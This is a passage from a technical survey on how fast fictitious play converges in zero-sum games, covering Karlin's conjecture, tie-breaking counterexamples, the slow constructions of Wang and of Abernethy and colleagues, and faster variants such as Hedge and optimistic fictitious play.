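|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^2$ | $10^2$ | $10^2$ |
| 5 | $10^2$ | $10^5$ | $10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^2$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{18}$ |

These numbers illustrate how the exponents scale and do not predict how long a run would take. The constants in the construction shrink as $n$ grows, and a gap of 0.1 is easy to reach with ten boxes, where the value of the game is only 0.1. The ten-box run has a gap of 0.1 after ten rounds, when the seeker has opened every box once and the hider has used one box twice and another not at all. Convergence becomes slow at smaller gaps. Keeping the leading constants in the recursion gives a gap of about $0.066\, t^{-1/10}$ for ten boxes, so a gap of 0.001 would take on the order of $10^{18}$ rounds, compared with about a million for two boxes.

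Robinson's bound holds however ties are broken, and the counterexample shows that the exponent in any bound this general must go to zero as the number of actions grows. This matters when fictitious play relies on a best-response oracle, because the oracle may return any of several equally good responses. A guarantee that covers every oracle must therefore hold even for the worst choices among them.

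It is much less clear that the counterexample describes what players would do. The tie-breaks follow a schedule that depends on the whole history of play, and the players have to coordinate them over longer and longer stretches. Abernethy and colleagues object that such play is "by no means natural", even though it satisfies the definition of fictitious play. Daskalakis and Pan's own simulations support the objection, since the gap seemed to fall at Karlin's rate when they broke ties at random on the same identity matrices.

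### A fixed priority order

Abernethy and colleagues therefore studied players who each settle every tie by a priority order among their actions that stays fixed during play. The two players may have different orders. Most software breaks ties this way by default, since a routine that finds the largest entry in a list usually returns the first one when several are tied.

Even the two-box run violates this condition. The hider stays in box 2 at the tie after round 2 but in box 1 at the same tie after round 12, which no fixed order allows. The levelling step with three boxes also violates it, because the hider has to divide the rounds between two boxes that remain tied throughout.

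Abernethy and colleagues proved that with fixed priorities, fictitious play has a gap of at most

$$\frac{8 A_{\max}}{\sqrt{t}}$$

on every diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest of them. In the hiding game, this allows each box to hold a different prize. The bound doesn't depend on the number of boxes. On the identity matrix, it guarantees a gap of 0.1 within 6,400 rounds and a gap of 0.001 within 64 million, for ten boxes or ten thousand. It was the first improvement on Robinson's bound for any class of games with three or more actions per player.

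The proof depends on play alternating between phases in which the players are on the same box and phases in which they are on different ones. Suppose both are on box $i$. Each round makes $i$ more attractive to the seeker, who stays, and less attractive to the hider, who eventually moves to another box $j$. While the seeker opens $i$ and the hider uses $j$, only $i$ becomes less attractive to the hider, so the hider has no reason to leave $j$, and the fixed priority rules out moving to a box that is merely tied with it. Only $j$ becomes more attractive to the seeker, so the next change must be the seeker moving to $j$, which puts both players on the same box again.

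To bound the length of these phases, Abernethy and colleagues give each box a weight. A box's shortfall for a player is how far it falls short of that player's best choice, and its weight is the sum of its shortfalls for the hider and the seeker, divided by its prize. While both players are on box $i$, the hider's shortfall for box $j$ shrinks by as much as the seeker's grows. When the hider moves to $j$, the hider's shortfall there is zero, so the weight is the seeker's shortfall divided by the prize. The seeker's shortfall then shrinks by the prize in $j$ each round, so the seeker takes at least as many rounds as the weight of $j$ to follow.

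The weights of the boxes rise whenever the total gap rises. When the players meet on box $j$, its weight drops to zero, and box $i$, which they have left, ends up with at least the weight that $j$ had. So once the total gap is large, only the current box can have a small weight, which means the phases must get longer as the total gap grows. Each pair of phases adds at most $2A_{\max}$ to the total gap, and the square root follows by the arithmetic already given for these games.

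The exponent cannot be improved for the identity matrix. With this matrix, a player who switches boxes overshoots by exactly one point if the old box has priority over the new one, and by nothing otherwise. A player can move to a box of higher priority at most $n-1$ times in a row, so in any $n$ successive pairs of phases each player overshoots at least once, and the total gap rises by at least 2. The phases also can't be much longer than the total gap. Together, these bounds imply that the duality gap stays above a constant times $1/(n\sqrt{t})$. Abernethy and colleagues think the factor of $n$ is probably an artefact of the proof.

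Some ways of breaking ties give even faster convergence than a fixed order. If the players always broke ties as in Daskalakis and Pan's padding rounds, the total gap would stay at 1 and the duality gap would be $1/t$. On the same matrix, the rate can be $t^{-1}$, $t^{-1/2}$ or $t^{-1/n}$, depending only on how the players break ties.

The argument for fixed priorities doesn't carry over to general matrices. When a matrix has nonzero entries off the diagonal, one action can affect the scores of many others, so the players may pass through several phases on different actions before they meet again, and the weights no longer keep pace with the total gap. Abernethy and colleagues took their results on random ten-by-ten games as a sign that the weak form was true anyway. Random payoffs almost never produce ties, so the experiment did test the weak form, but a hundred random games can easily miss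 a rare type of game in which convergence is slow. Wang found such a game in 2025, which refuted the weak form as well.

### Rock-paper-scissors with more actions

Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved Karlin's rate for another family of games, this time without requiring ties to be broken in a fixed order. Each game has $n$ actions arranged in a circle. Each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it, and draws with all the others. The stakes can differ between winning match-ups. With three actions and equal stakes, this is ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

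The result requires the two players to start from the same strategy and break ties in the same way, so that they always choose the same action. The gap is then $O(t^{-1/2})$ for any tie-breaking rule, including one that an adversary adapts to the history of play.

Ties do little harm here because of the circular structure. When both players use action $i$, the score of action $i+1$ rises, the score of action $i-1$ falls, and no other score changes. Only action $i+1$ can catch up with action $i$, so once the top score has risen above its initial level, play goes round the circle in a fixed order. A tie can then arise only between the current action and the next one. If the tie-breaking rule keeps the players on the current action, the next one is strictly ahead a round later and they have to switch. An adversary can delay each switch by one round but can't choose which action comes next, and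 Daskalakis and Pan's construction depends on that choice.

The last step is to show that the runs get longer. A run on action $i$ lasts until action $i+1$ has made up its deficit. Action $i+1$ built up that deficit the last time round the circle, during the run on action $i+2$, when it lost points in every round. A long run therefore leaves a large deficit, which makes a later run long. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use this to prove by induction that each run lasts at least a constant multiple of the top score, minus another constant. Each switch raises the top score by at most the largest stake, so the square root follows as it did for the diagonal games.

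Lazarsfeld and colleagues define a "tournament" rule that settles each tie in favour of the new action, which is also the one that beats the current action. They prove that total regret stays constant under this rule for any number of actions, provided that all stakes are 1 and both players open with the same action. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the rule keeps play on the continuous-time path. No priority order can express the rule, because it ranks paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors.

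With unequal stakes, exact ties are no longer certain, so the guarantee for the whole family is still $t^{-1/2}$. This guarantee also does not cover players who start from different strategies. Diagonal matrices and these circular games remain special cases, and Abernethy and colleagues (2026) list it as an open problem to determine which properties of a matrix guarantee Karlin's rate.

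## Games that converge slowly without ties

In Wang's counterexample to the weak form of Karlin's conjecture, each player has ten actions, nine from three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and one extra action that the players use once. After the first round, each player has exactly one best response in every round, so no tie-breaking rule can change the play, and the gap still falls only at the rate $t^{-1/3}$. Daskalakis and Pan had slowed play on the identity matrix by repeatedly restarting a smaller game, which required carefully timed tie-breaks, whereas the payoffs cause the restarts in Wang's game.

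### Three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors

The nine recurring actions have the payoff matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & B & -B \\ -B & A & B \\ B & -B & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \approx -\begin{pmatrix} 0.079 & 0.060 & 0.083 \\ 0.060 & 0.023 & 0.028 \\ 0.083 & 0.028 & 0.056 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ is the rock-paper-scissors matrix and the entries of $B$ are rounded to three decimals. $M$ is skew-symmetric, so two players who open with the same action make the same choice in every round, and the gap is again twice the top score divided by $t$.

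Suppose the players are using the first block of three actions. Within this block, play follows ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with runs that get longer and a top score that rises more and more slowly. Each round also raises every score in the second block by 0.02 to 0.08 points, because the payoffs there come from $-B$, and lowers every score in the third block by the same amounts. The scores in the second block eventually overtake those in the first, and the players move there. Play in the second block then raises the scores in the third, and play in the third raises the scores in the first. The players therefore cycle through rock, paper and scissors within each block, and also cycle through the blocks.

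The entries of $B$ are unequal, so a block's three scores also shift relative to one another while the players are in other blocks. For example, phase 11 of the outer loop takes place in the second block. It starts with the relative scores that plain rock-paper-scissors has after 4,476 rounds, lasts 20,282 rounds, and ends with the relative scores of round 24,758. Phases 12 and 13 then move the block's relative scores back to those of round 7,212, where phase 14 starts. This makes the runs short again without undoing any of the top score's increase. If phase 14 had started from round 24,758 instead, the runs would have been long and the top score would have increased only a few times.

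For this to work in every phase, Wang had to choose $B$ so that the scores at the end of one phase are those needed at the start of the next. The scores at the start of phase $k$ and the number of times the players use each action during it are both quadratic in $k$, so it is enough to match the coefficients of $k^2$, $k$ and 1, which gives a single matrix equation. Wang found a solution by a brute-force search over possible starting and stopping points for the inner loop.

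The move to the next block also has to happen in exactly the right round. At the end of every phase the next block's best action is ahead by 1/27. The last rounds of a phase are all paper, and each of them raises that action's score by 0.06, so one round earlier it was still behind. (Wang's stated condition is that 1/27 be smaller than every entry of $-B$. The smallest is 7/300, or about 0.023, so the condition fails, but the gain of 0.06 is enough for the handover.)

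The tenth action sets the starting scores. All scores are zero before the first round, so the players must break a tie, and the construction requires both to open with this setup action. Every other action beats it by an amount chosen to give the other nine actions the scores that phase 1 requires, including tiny offsets that prevent later ties within a block. The setup action's own score then only falls, so neither player uses it again. A tie-breaking order that ranks the setup action first produces this run. If the players break ties at random, both open with the setup action with probability 1/100, and they then face no further ties.

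### The rate, and one number worked out

Phase $k$ lasts $108k^2 + 596k + 658$ rounds and raises the top score by $4k + 17\tfrac{1}{27}$. Adding up the earlier phases, phase $k$ begins after

$$T_k = 36k^3 + 244k^2 + 378k - 658$$

rounds, not counting the setup round, with a top score of $2k^2 + \tfrac{406}{27}k$. The score grows like $k^2$ and the time like $k^3$, so for large $k$

$$\mathrm{Gap} \approx \frac{2 \cdot 2k^2}{36k^3} = \frac{1}{9k} \approx 0.37\, t^{-1/3}.$$

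Wang's simulation gave about $0.36\,t^{-1/3}$.

At the start of phase 11, the formula gives $T_{11} = 80{,}940$ rounds and a top score of 407.4. The setup round adds one to the round count. It also adds 62.8 to every score, because all nine scores have to start above zero. The gap is therefore $2 \times 470.3 / 80{,}941 = 0.0116$. Plain rock-paper-scissors has a gap of 0.0047 after the same number of rounds.

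This comparison favours Wang's game because its payoffs are larger. The setup action loses to one of the others by 79.9, while rock-paper-scissors has stakes of 1. Dividing all the payoffs by 79.9 puts them between −1 and 1 and doesn't change the players' choices, but it also divides the gap by 79.9.

| Start of phase | Rounds | Gap, payoffs as built | Gap, payoffs in [−1, 1] | Plain rock-paper-scissors |
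|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80,941 | 0.0116 | 0.000145 | 0.0047 |
| 101 | $4.0 \times 10^7$ | 0.00111 | 0.0000139 | 0.00021 |
| 1,001 | $3.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.000111 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000070 |

With equal stakes, the supposedly slow game has a smaller gap than rock-paper-scissors in every row, although its lead shrinks. It falls behind only after about $6 \times 10^{14}$ rounds, which would take a week at a billion rounds per second. By then both gaps are near $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

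The setup action causes all of this handicap, since the nine recurring actions already have payoffs between −1 and 1. If the players start with scores left over from earlier play, as Robinson's theorem allows, the nine-action game needs no setup. After 80,940 rounds, its total gap divided by the number of rounds is then 0.0096, about twice the figure for rock-paper-scissors. The starting scores therefore strongly affect how slow the game looks over a realistic number of rounds, but they don't affect the exponent.

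### One step that repeats

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, by Abernethy and colleagues, proves that play without ties can converge even more slowly than the $t^{-1/3}$ rate in Wang's game. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, the paper constructs a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player and a gap of $\Theta(t^{-1/k})$. As in Wang's game, the players must start with a setup action, and every later best response is unique.

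The construction enlarges a parent game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ into one with rate $t^{-1/(k+1)}$. It adds $2k+3$ actions and leaves the parent's payoff matrix unchanged. The first parent is rock-paper-scissors, with starting scores that avoid ties. Phase $q$ of play consists of $3q+5$ rounds of rock, $3q+6$ of paper and $3q+7$ of scissors, and raises the top score by 1.

In outer phase $q$ of the enlarged game, the players go through the rock-paper-scissors phases $q, q+1, \dots, 2q-1$. With $q = 100$ these are phases 100 to 199, which take 136,350 rounds and raise the top score by 100. The players then use the added actions, which return the relative scores to what they were at the start of phase 101. Without this reset, play would continue to phase 200, the phase number would double with each outer phase, and the whole run would be ordinary rock-paper-scissors. With the reset, outer phase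 $q$ adds about $q$ to the top score and takes on the order of $q^2$ rounds. After many outer phases the top score is of order $q^2$ and the time of order $q^3$, so the rate is $t^{-1/3}$, as in Wang's game. Each further enlargement raises both powers of $q$ by one.

One of the added actions, the endpoint action, ends the sequence of parent phases on time. In the first enlargement it earns the same as rock, except for one point less against paper and one point more against scissors. Each parent phase contains one more round of scissors than of paper, so the endpoint action gains exactly one point on rock per phase. It starts outer phase $q$ almost $q$ points behind rock and moves slightly ahead when the last of the $q$ parent phases ends. The players then use it for a single round, which gives the first reset action the highest total.

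The other $2(k+1)$ actions carry out the reset, in two groups. The players use the first group to lower the scores of all the parent's actions, then the second to raise them by different amounts until the relative scores are right for the next outer phase. Lowering the scores first prevents any of the parent's actions from taking the lead too early. The top score stays level throughout the reset, apart from tiny differences that prevent ties.

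Skew-symmetry makes these payoffs hard to choose. An entry that determines how a reset action changes a parent action's score also determines, with the opposite sign, how the parent action changes the reset action's score. So in every outer phase, the payoffs that restore the parent's scores must also keep the reset actions from leading before their turn. The counts and scores are polynomials in $q$, as they were for Wang, so these requirements reduce to finitely many equations between coefficients. Each group has $k+1$ actions because a polynomial of degree $k$ has $k+1$ coefficients, though Abernethy and colleagues don't claim that so many are necessary.

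The recursion keeps one copy of the parent at each step, so the number of actions grows quadratically with $k$, with 11 actions for $t^{-1/3}$, 20 for $t^{-1/4}$ and 31 for $t^{-1/5}$. Wang's game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and keeping three copies at every step would make the number of actions grow exponentially. A separate construction in the same paper reaches $t^{-1/3}$ with seven actions.

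Abernethy and colleagues developed these games partly in conversation with AI models, beginning in the summer of 2026. According to their methodology statement, they used two ChatGPT models, 5.6 Sol and 6 Astra, and an early internal Google version of Gemini 4 Pro. The exchanges first produced a game with rate $t^{-1/4}$. ChatGPT then helped develop the general recursion, and Gemini helped simplify the construction and the proof. The three mathematicians verified and simplified the results themselves and take responsibility for them. They add that the Cogentic team at Google obtained a similar result with an internal Gemini model.

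They also formalised the construction in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The formal proof covers the first game, the recursive step, the uniqueness of the best responses and the rate. ChatGPT helped write it, but readers don't have to trust ChatGPT, since Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. A human still has to check that the formal statements mean the same as the theorem in the paper.

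### No exponent covers every game

No fixed $\gamma > 0$ makes the gap $O(t^{-\gamma})$ in every game, even if the constant may depend on the game. Any $k$ larger than $1/\gamma$ gives a counterexample. For $\gamma = 1/100$, taking $k = 101$ gives one with 10,399 actions. Each single game still has a polynomial rate, by Robinson's bound. Daskalakis and Pan had already shown that no exponent works for all games when players may break ties in any way, and the same now holds for players who never face a tie after the first round.

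The next table gives the exponent of $t$ for several sizes of game. Robinson's bound holds for every game, so no game of a given size can have a smaller exponent than the one in the last column.

| Actions per player | Recursive games, no ties after round one | Identity matrix, worst tie-breaks | Robinson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/11 | 1/20 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 1/20 | 1/38 |
| 44 | 1/6 | 1/44 | 1/86 |
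| 76 | 1/8 | 1/76 | 1/150 |

With $n$ actions, the exponent for the recursive games is $1/(\sqrt{n+5}-1)$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the exponent in Robinson's bound shrinks like $1/(2n)$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 with 76 actions takes $10^8$ rounds at the recursive games' rate and $10^{150}$ at Robinson's. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether games without ties can be as slow as $t^{-\Theta(1/n)}$, which would match Robinson's bound up to a constant factor in the exponent.

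The constants again greatly affect what one would observe. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap of the eleven-action game is eventually about $3.2 \times 10^{-11}\, t^{-1/3}$. It stays below the gap of plain rock-paper-scissors until about $5 \times 10^{63}$ rounds, when both are near $2 \times 10^{-32}$. The constant for the twenty-action game is $1.7 \times 10^{-56}$. These values reflect cautious choices of parameters, and Abernethy and colleagues don't claim that slow games need such extreme payoffs. Wang's ten-action game has the same exponent as the eleven-action one and a constant more than a hundred million times larger. The 2026 games settle a question about exponents, but they are little help in estimating how long fictitious play must run to reach a useful accuracy.

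### How typical are slow games?

Abernethy and colleagues also simulated their games in exact arithmetic, using a method that processes long stretches of rounds at once. They ran the eleven-action game for $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ rounds, by which point the gap was within 0.01% of the predicted value, and a 44-action game for about $10^{1935}$ rounds. These runs confirm the theorem for the games it covers, but they don't show how often such games occur.

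The evidence on that point comes from matrices with random payoffs, and all of it favours Karlin's rate. Daskalakis and Pan saw a rate of roughly $t^{-1/2}$ in their 2014 simulations, which they described as preliminary. Markakis and Santorinaios report the same rate for ordinary fictitious play. In their test on a 50-by-50 game with normally distributed payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, fictitious play took about 195 seconds on a home computer to reach a gap of $10^{-4}$.

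No theorem supports these observations. Daskalakis and Pan asked in 2014 whether random games satisfy Karlin's conjecture, and Markakis and Santorinaios still listed the question as open in June 2026. The proofs of the $t^{-1/2}$ rate cover diagonal matrices and the circular variants of rock-paper-scissors, and a matrix with independent random payoffs almost never has either form.

Simulation can't settle the question, partly because of sample size. Finding no slow games among 100 random ones shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such games are slow. Measured exponents are also imprecise. Over a thousandfold increase in the number of rounds, a gap that falls like $t^{-0.45}$ ends up only 1.4 times as large as one that falls like $t^{-0.5}$, and fluctuations during play can easily hide a difference that small.

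A more serious problem is that the slow regime may begin long after the simulation has stopped. The eleven-action game is an extreme case because it opens with a reset that lasts about nine trillion rounds. The top score hardly changes during this reset, so the gap is $2/t$ when payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A billion-round simulation would show a gap of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and a perfect $1/t$ curve, making the game look like one of the fastest known. The true exponent of Wang's game appears much sooner, but the size of its rescaled gap alone would not identify it as slow either.

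There is some reason to think that slow games are rare in the strict sense. Both constructions depend on equations that the payoffs satisfy exactly. A small random change to the matrix would break these equations, and the errors would build up from phase to phase until the pattern failed. The convergence rate after that is unclear. If it returned to $t^{-1/2}$, these particular games would have probability zero under any continuous distribution of payoffs, so random sampling would not find them.

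A proof of Karlin's rate for random payoffs would still not cover many games of practical interest. In a game with many moves, a strategy specifies what to do in every situation, so two strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn exactly the same payoff. The payoff matrix of such a game therefore contains many ties, which independent random payoffs almost never produce.

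## Changes to the rule that speed it up

The slow convergence in some games is specific to one particular rule. Small changes to that rule give better guarantees or, in experiments, faster convergence. Two descriptions of fictitious play from outside game theory show which parts of the rule can be changed.

In online learning, fictitious play is the follow-the-leader rule. A larger family of rules, follow-the-regularised-leader, picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

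$$x^\top V(t) - \frac{\phi(x)}{\eta},$$

where $V(t)$ is the vector of scores, $\phi$ is a strictly convex penalty on concentrating on a few actions, and $\eta$ is a step size. As Lazarsfeld and colleagues note, the penalty fades as $\eta$ grows, and the limit is fictitious play. A player could therefore keep some of the penalty, so that the response changes gradually with the scores, or could add a prediction of the next round to the scores.

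In optimisation, fictitious play is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm from 1956. That algorithm looks for the corner of a convex set that is best according to a linear approximation at the current point, then moves part of the way towards it. In a matrix game the current point is the pair of average strategies and the corner is a pair of best responses, so the row player's update is

$$\bar x_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,\bar x_t + \gamma_t\, e_{i_t},$$

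where $e_{i_t}$ is the strategy that always plays the best response $i_t$. Gidel, Jebara and Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems*, credit Hammond's 1984 thesis with the observation that $\gamma_t = 1/(t+1)$ gives exactly fictitious play.

Hough (2026), in *Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved that the gap also goes to zero with other step sizes, as long as the steps shrink to zero and have an infinite sum. One example is $2/(t+2)$, which weights each round by its number, so early play counts for less. The theorem gives no rate for matrix games, and Hough notes that nobody knows whether schedules other than $1/t$ can be as slow as fictitious play.

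### Softening the best response

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta V_i(t)}$. After three rounds of the hand calculation for rock-paper-scissors, the scores were (−2, 1, 1). With $\eta = 1/2$, Hedge would play rock with probability 0.10 and paper and scissors with probability 0.45 each. Hedge needs no tie-breaking rule, whereas fictitious play would use one to choose either paper or scissors and play it with probability 1.

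Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, give Hedge's regret with $n$ actions as $O(\sqrt{T \log n})$, against any opponent. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Assume that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and follow the quantity

$$\Phi(t) = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_i e^{\eta V_i(t)},$$

which starts at $(\ln n)/\eta$ and is never smaller than the highest score. If the player uses the probabilities $p$ and the actions' payoffs in that round are $u$, then $\Phi$ changes by

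$$\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\eta u_i} \le p^\top u + \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma for numbers in an interval of length 2. The term $p^\top u$ is what the player earns in the round. Adding up $T$ rounds shows that the highest score exceeds the player's total earnings by at most $(\ln n)/\eta + \eta T/2$. This difference is the regret, and choosing $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln n / T}$ makes the bound $\sqrt{2T \ln n}$. When both players use Hedge, their average regrets add up to the duality gap of their average strategies, so

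$$\mathrm{Gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln n}{T}} .$$

Here the number of actions affects only the constant, and only through its logarithm, whereas in the guarantees for fictitious play it affects the exponent of $t$.

| Rule and game | Exponent, 10 actions | Exponent, 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, every game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fictitious play, slow games without ties | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| Fictitious play, identity matrix, worst tie-breaks | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
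| Fictitious play, Robinson's bound | 1/18 | 1/1,998 |

The exponent 1/3 comes from Wang's game. The exponent 1/30 comes from a game with 956 actions in the recursive family of Abernethy and colleagues. Adding 44 actions that lose to everything else brings that game to 1,000 actions. Hedge guarantees a gap of 0.1 after 1,843 rounds with ten actions and after 5,527 rounds with 1,000.

Hedge's better guarantee doesn't mean that it converges faster in a given game. In Wang's game with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, fictitious play has a gap of 0.000145 after 80,941 rounds, while the bound for Hedge is still 0.015. The bound drops below the actual gap of fictitious play only after roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. But Hedge's guaranteed rate holds for every payoff matrix. It also holds when the opponent follows some other rule, because the calculation assumed nothing about the opponent.

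Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Daskalakis and Pan cite for the same $t^{-1/2}$ rate, softens the response with noise instead. The noise has to be of order $\sqrt{T}$, since otherwise the rule would be almost the same as follow-the-leader. Much less softening is enough in some games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the circular versions of rock-paper-scissors, even with a large constant $\eta$, for almost every starting strategy, provided both players start with the same one.

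*A Generalized Frank-Wolfe Method With "Dual Averaging" for Strongly Convex Composite Optimization* (2021) describes logistic fictitious play, in which each player draws an action from a softened best response and averages it in as usual. If the softening stays fixed relative to the average payoffs, every action keeps a positive probability, so the players can't settle on an equilibrium that leaves an action out. Hedge avoids this because it applies $\eta$ to cumulative scores. Differences in average payoff make the gaps between these scores keep growing, so the softening fades relative to the average payoffs.

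### Predicting the opponent

Optimistic fictitious play reduces the overshooting by counting the opponent's latest action twice, as a guess that the opponent will repeat it.

To see why this helps, suppose that the players use row $i$ and column $j$, and that row $i'$ and column $j'$ have the best scores after the round. The total gap is then

$$G(t+1) = \big[V_{i'}(t) + a_{i'j}\big] - \big[U_{j'}(t) + a_{ij'}\big] \le G(t) + a_{i'j} - a_{ij'} .$$

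If the players guessed correctly, then $i' = i$ and $j' = j$, so the last two terms cancel and the total gap can't grow. It can fall, which never happens in ordinary fictitious play.

In rock-paper-scissors, with the same tie-breaking order as before, both players open with rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, which brings all scores back to zero. They then repeat paper, scissors, rock forever, and the top score never exceeds 1. The gap is therefore at most $2/t$, and it is zero after every third round from round 6 on. It stays at or below 0.01 from round 200 at the latest, compared with about round 17,800 for ordinary play.

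Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved that the total regret stays below a constant in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium has both players randomising, whatever the tie-breaking rule, so the gap falls like $1/t$. One such game is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the row player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. The proof gives a constant of 72 for this game. With two actions per player, the scores move in a plane, and play goes through the four pairs of best responses in a fixed order. Once the total gap is large, a single round moves the scores only a small step in that plane, so the predicted and true scores lead to the same pair of actions and the total gap stops growing.

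With more actions, the predictions sometimes fail and the total gap rises. No one has proved that these rises stay bounded, but experiments suggest they do. Lazarsfeld and colleagues ran both rules for 10,000 rounds from 100 random starting points. In games with 50 actions and random payoffs between 0 and 1, the average total regret was 177.0 for ordinary play and 13.0 for optimistic play, which means gaps of about 0.018 and 0.0013. In circular rock-paper-scissors with 50 actions, the figures were 242.7 and 2.5.

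In the random games, however, optimistic regret grew from 4.3 with 15 actions to 13.0 with 50, so any constant depends on the size of the game. The third family tested was identity matrices, so the experiments didn't include any game that is slow without adversarial tie-breaking. Since those games can look fast for a very long time, 10,000 rounds would probably have been too few to learn much from them anyway.

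For players who combine optimism with softening, there is a proven bound for games of any size. The rule of Soleymani and Piliouras keeps each player's regret below $96\sqrt{2}\,(2 + \ln n)$ in two-player games with $n$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, however long they play. For ten actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, this bounds the gap by about $2{,}300/T$. Because the constant is large, Hedge has the better guarantee for the first 300,000 rounds, until both guarantee a gap near 0.008.

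Brown's original alternating rule also gives the second player fresher information, but it doesn't bring the same improvement. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in Matching Pennies, the total regret of alternating play is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ under any tie-breaking rule. Their proof shows that the number of rounds in each run of unchanged play is about equal to the total gap, and that at least half of the runs begin with a larger total gap than the previous run did. After $K$ runs, the regret is therefore at least of order $K$, but those runs take only on the order of $K^2$ rounds.

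The proof requires the first player to open with a mixed strategy that puts an irrational weight above 3/4 on one action, which prevents ties at half of the switches. It doesn't cover players who open with a single action. Robinson had the impression that alternation is faster, and it could still be faster by a constant factor. Alternation does improve the exponent when players also soften their responses. According to Lazarsfeld and colleagues, earlier work achieved regret of order $T^{1/5}$ this way in two-by-two games.

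In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) have each player calculate, rather than guess, which action the opponent would choose next under ordinary fictitious play. The player adds that action to the opponent's counts and best-responds to the result. Only this last response enters the average. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule and optimistic play produce the same sequence of actions if they break ties in the same order.

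Cloud and colleagues extended Robinson's proof to the new rule by treating the added action as a small disturbance of the scores. The worst-case exponent is the same as Robinson's, so the proof doesn't show that the new rule is faster in general. (The argument should also apply to optimistic play, which disturbs the scores by one payoff column too.) They did prove a $1/t$ rate, under any tie-breaking rule, for circular rock-paper-scissors with three or four actions and for a ladder of actions in which each beats the one below it. On the ladder, ordinary fictitious play repeats each action for longer and longer before moving to the next, and anticipation avoids this repetition.

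A fair comparison should count best responses rather than rounds, because the anticipatory rule computes two per player in each round. Cloud and colleagues compared the rules on 1,000 random 30-by-30 games, using the worst payoff an opponent could inflict on each rule's average strategy. With the same number of best responses, the anticipatory rule was ahead in half of the games after about six responses and in essentially all of them after 130. The comparison ended at 200 best responses.

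### Choosing the step size

Averaging with equal weights limits the speed of all these rules, because after $t$ rounds, one more round moves the average by only about $1/t$. In the Frank-Wolfe view, the step $\gamma_t$ can instead be chosen afresh in each round. A greedy version would compute both players' best responses as usual, then pick the step between 0 and 1 that minimizes the duality gap of the new averages.

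Rock-paper-scissors shows why this isn't quite enough. If both players start at rock, the best response is paper. Moving towards paper lowers the gap until the strategy is one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses and the gap is 2/3. If the tie-breaking rule then picks paper again, any further move towards paper raises the gap, so the greedy step is zero and the players stay there.

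Markakis and Santorinaios noticed that their own program escaped only because rounding errors pushed it slightly past the tie. Their almost greedy fictitious play does this on purpose, by choosing the step from between a small $\delta$ and 1. In each round it

1. finds a best response for each player;
2. searches for the step in $[\delta, 1]$ that minimises the duality gap;
3. moves both averages towards the best responses by that step.

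In the example, scissors is strictly best after the forced step of size $\delta$. The next three useful steps have sizes 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and they reduce the gap to 1/3, 2/9 and 1/6 respectively. After $k$ useful steps the gap is about $2/(3k)$. Six of the first ten steps are useful, so the gap after ten steps is about 1/9, compared with 2/5 after ten rounds of ordinary play.

The theorem gives a rate of $O(1/(\kappa T))$, where $\kappa$ depends on the game. It builds on the lemma about quiet rounds, in which a step $\gamma$ multiplies the gap by $1-\gamma$. The margin by which a best response beats the other actions determines how large such a step can be. If the smaller of the two players' margins is always at least $\kappa$ times the gap $g$, then two rounds lower the gap by at least $\kappa g^2/4$, so the gap after $T$ rounds is about $8/(\kappa T)$.

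Markakis and Santorinaios define $\kappa$ as the largest value that the ratio of margin to gap can take, but the proof needs a value that the ratio never falls below. No positive number works for all pairs of strategies, because near a tie the margin is close to zero even if the gap is large. Such pairs do arise, since the greedy step usually stops exactly at a tie. Markakis and Santorinaios say that they were unable to bound $\kappa$. The $1/T$ rate is therefore better supported by their experiments than by the theorem.

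In random games with 50 and 500 actions, the gap fell roughly like $n/T$. The almost greedy rule took just over 4 seconds to reach a gap of $10^{-4}$ in a 50-by-50 game, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. The minimum step limits the final accuracy because forced steps can raise the gap. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the gap in rock-paper-scissors levelled off just below $10^{-2}$, in line with the predicted floor of order $\sqrt{\delta}$.

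### What each rule has to compute

When a game's matrix fits into memory, a player can read off every quantity these rules use. In a larger game, whether a rule is still usable depends on its entry in the table's last column. The rates in the table omit constants, except for Hedge, and $n$ is the number of actions per player.

| Rule | Best proven bound on the gap | Needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
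| Fictitious play, simultaneous or alternating | $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$ | one best response per player |
| Hedge | $\sqrt{8 \ln n / t}$ | the payoff of every action |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | $t^{-1/2}$ | a best response to noisy scores |
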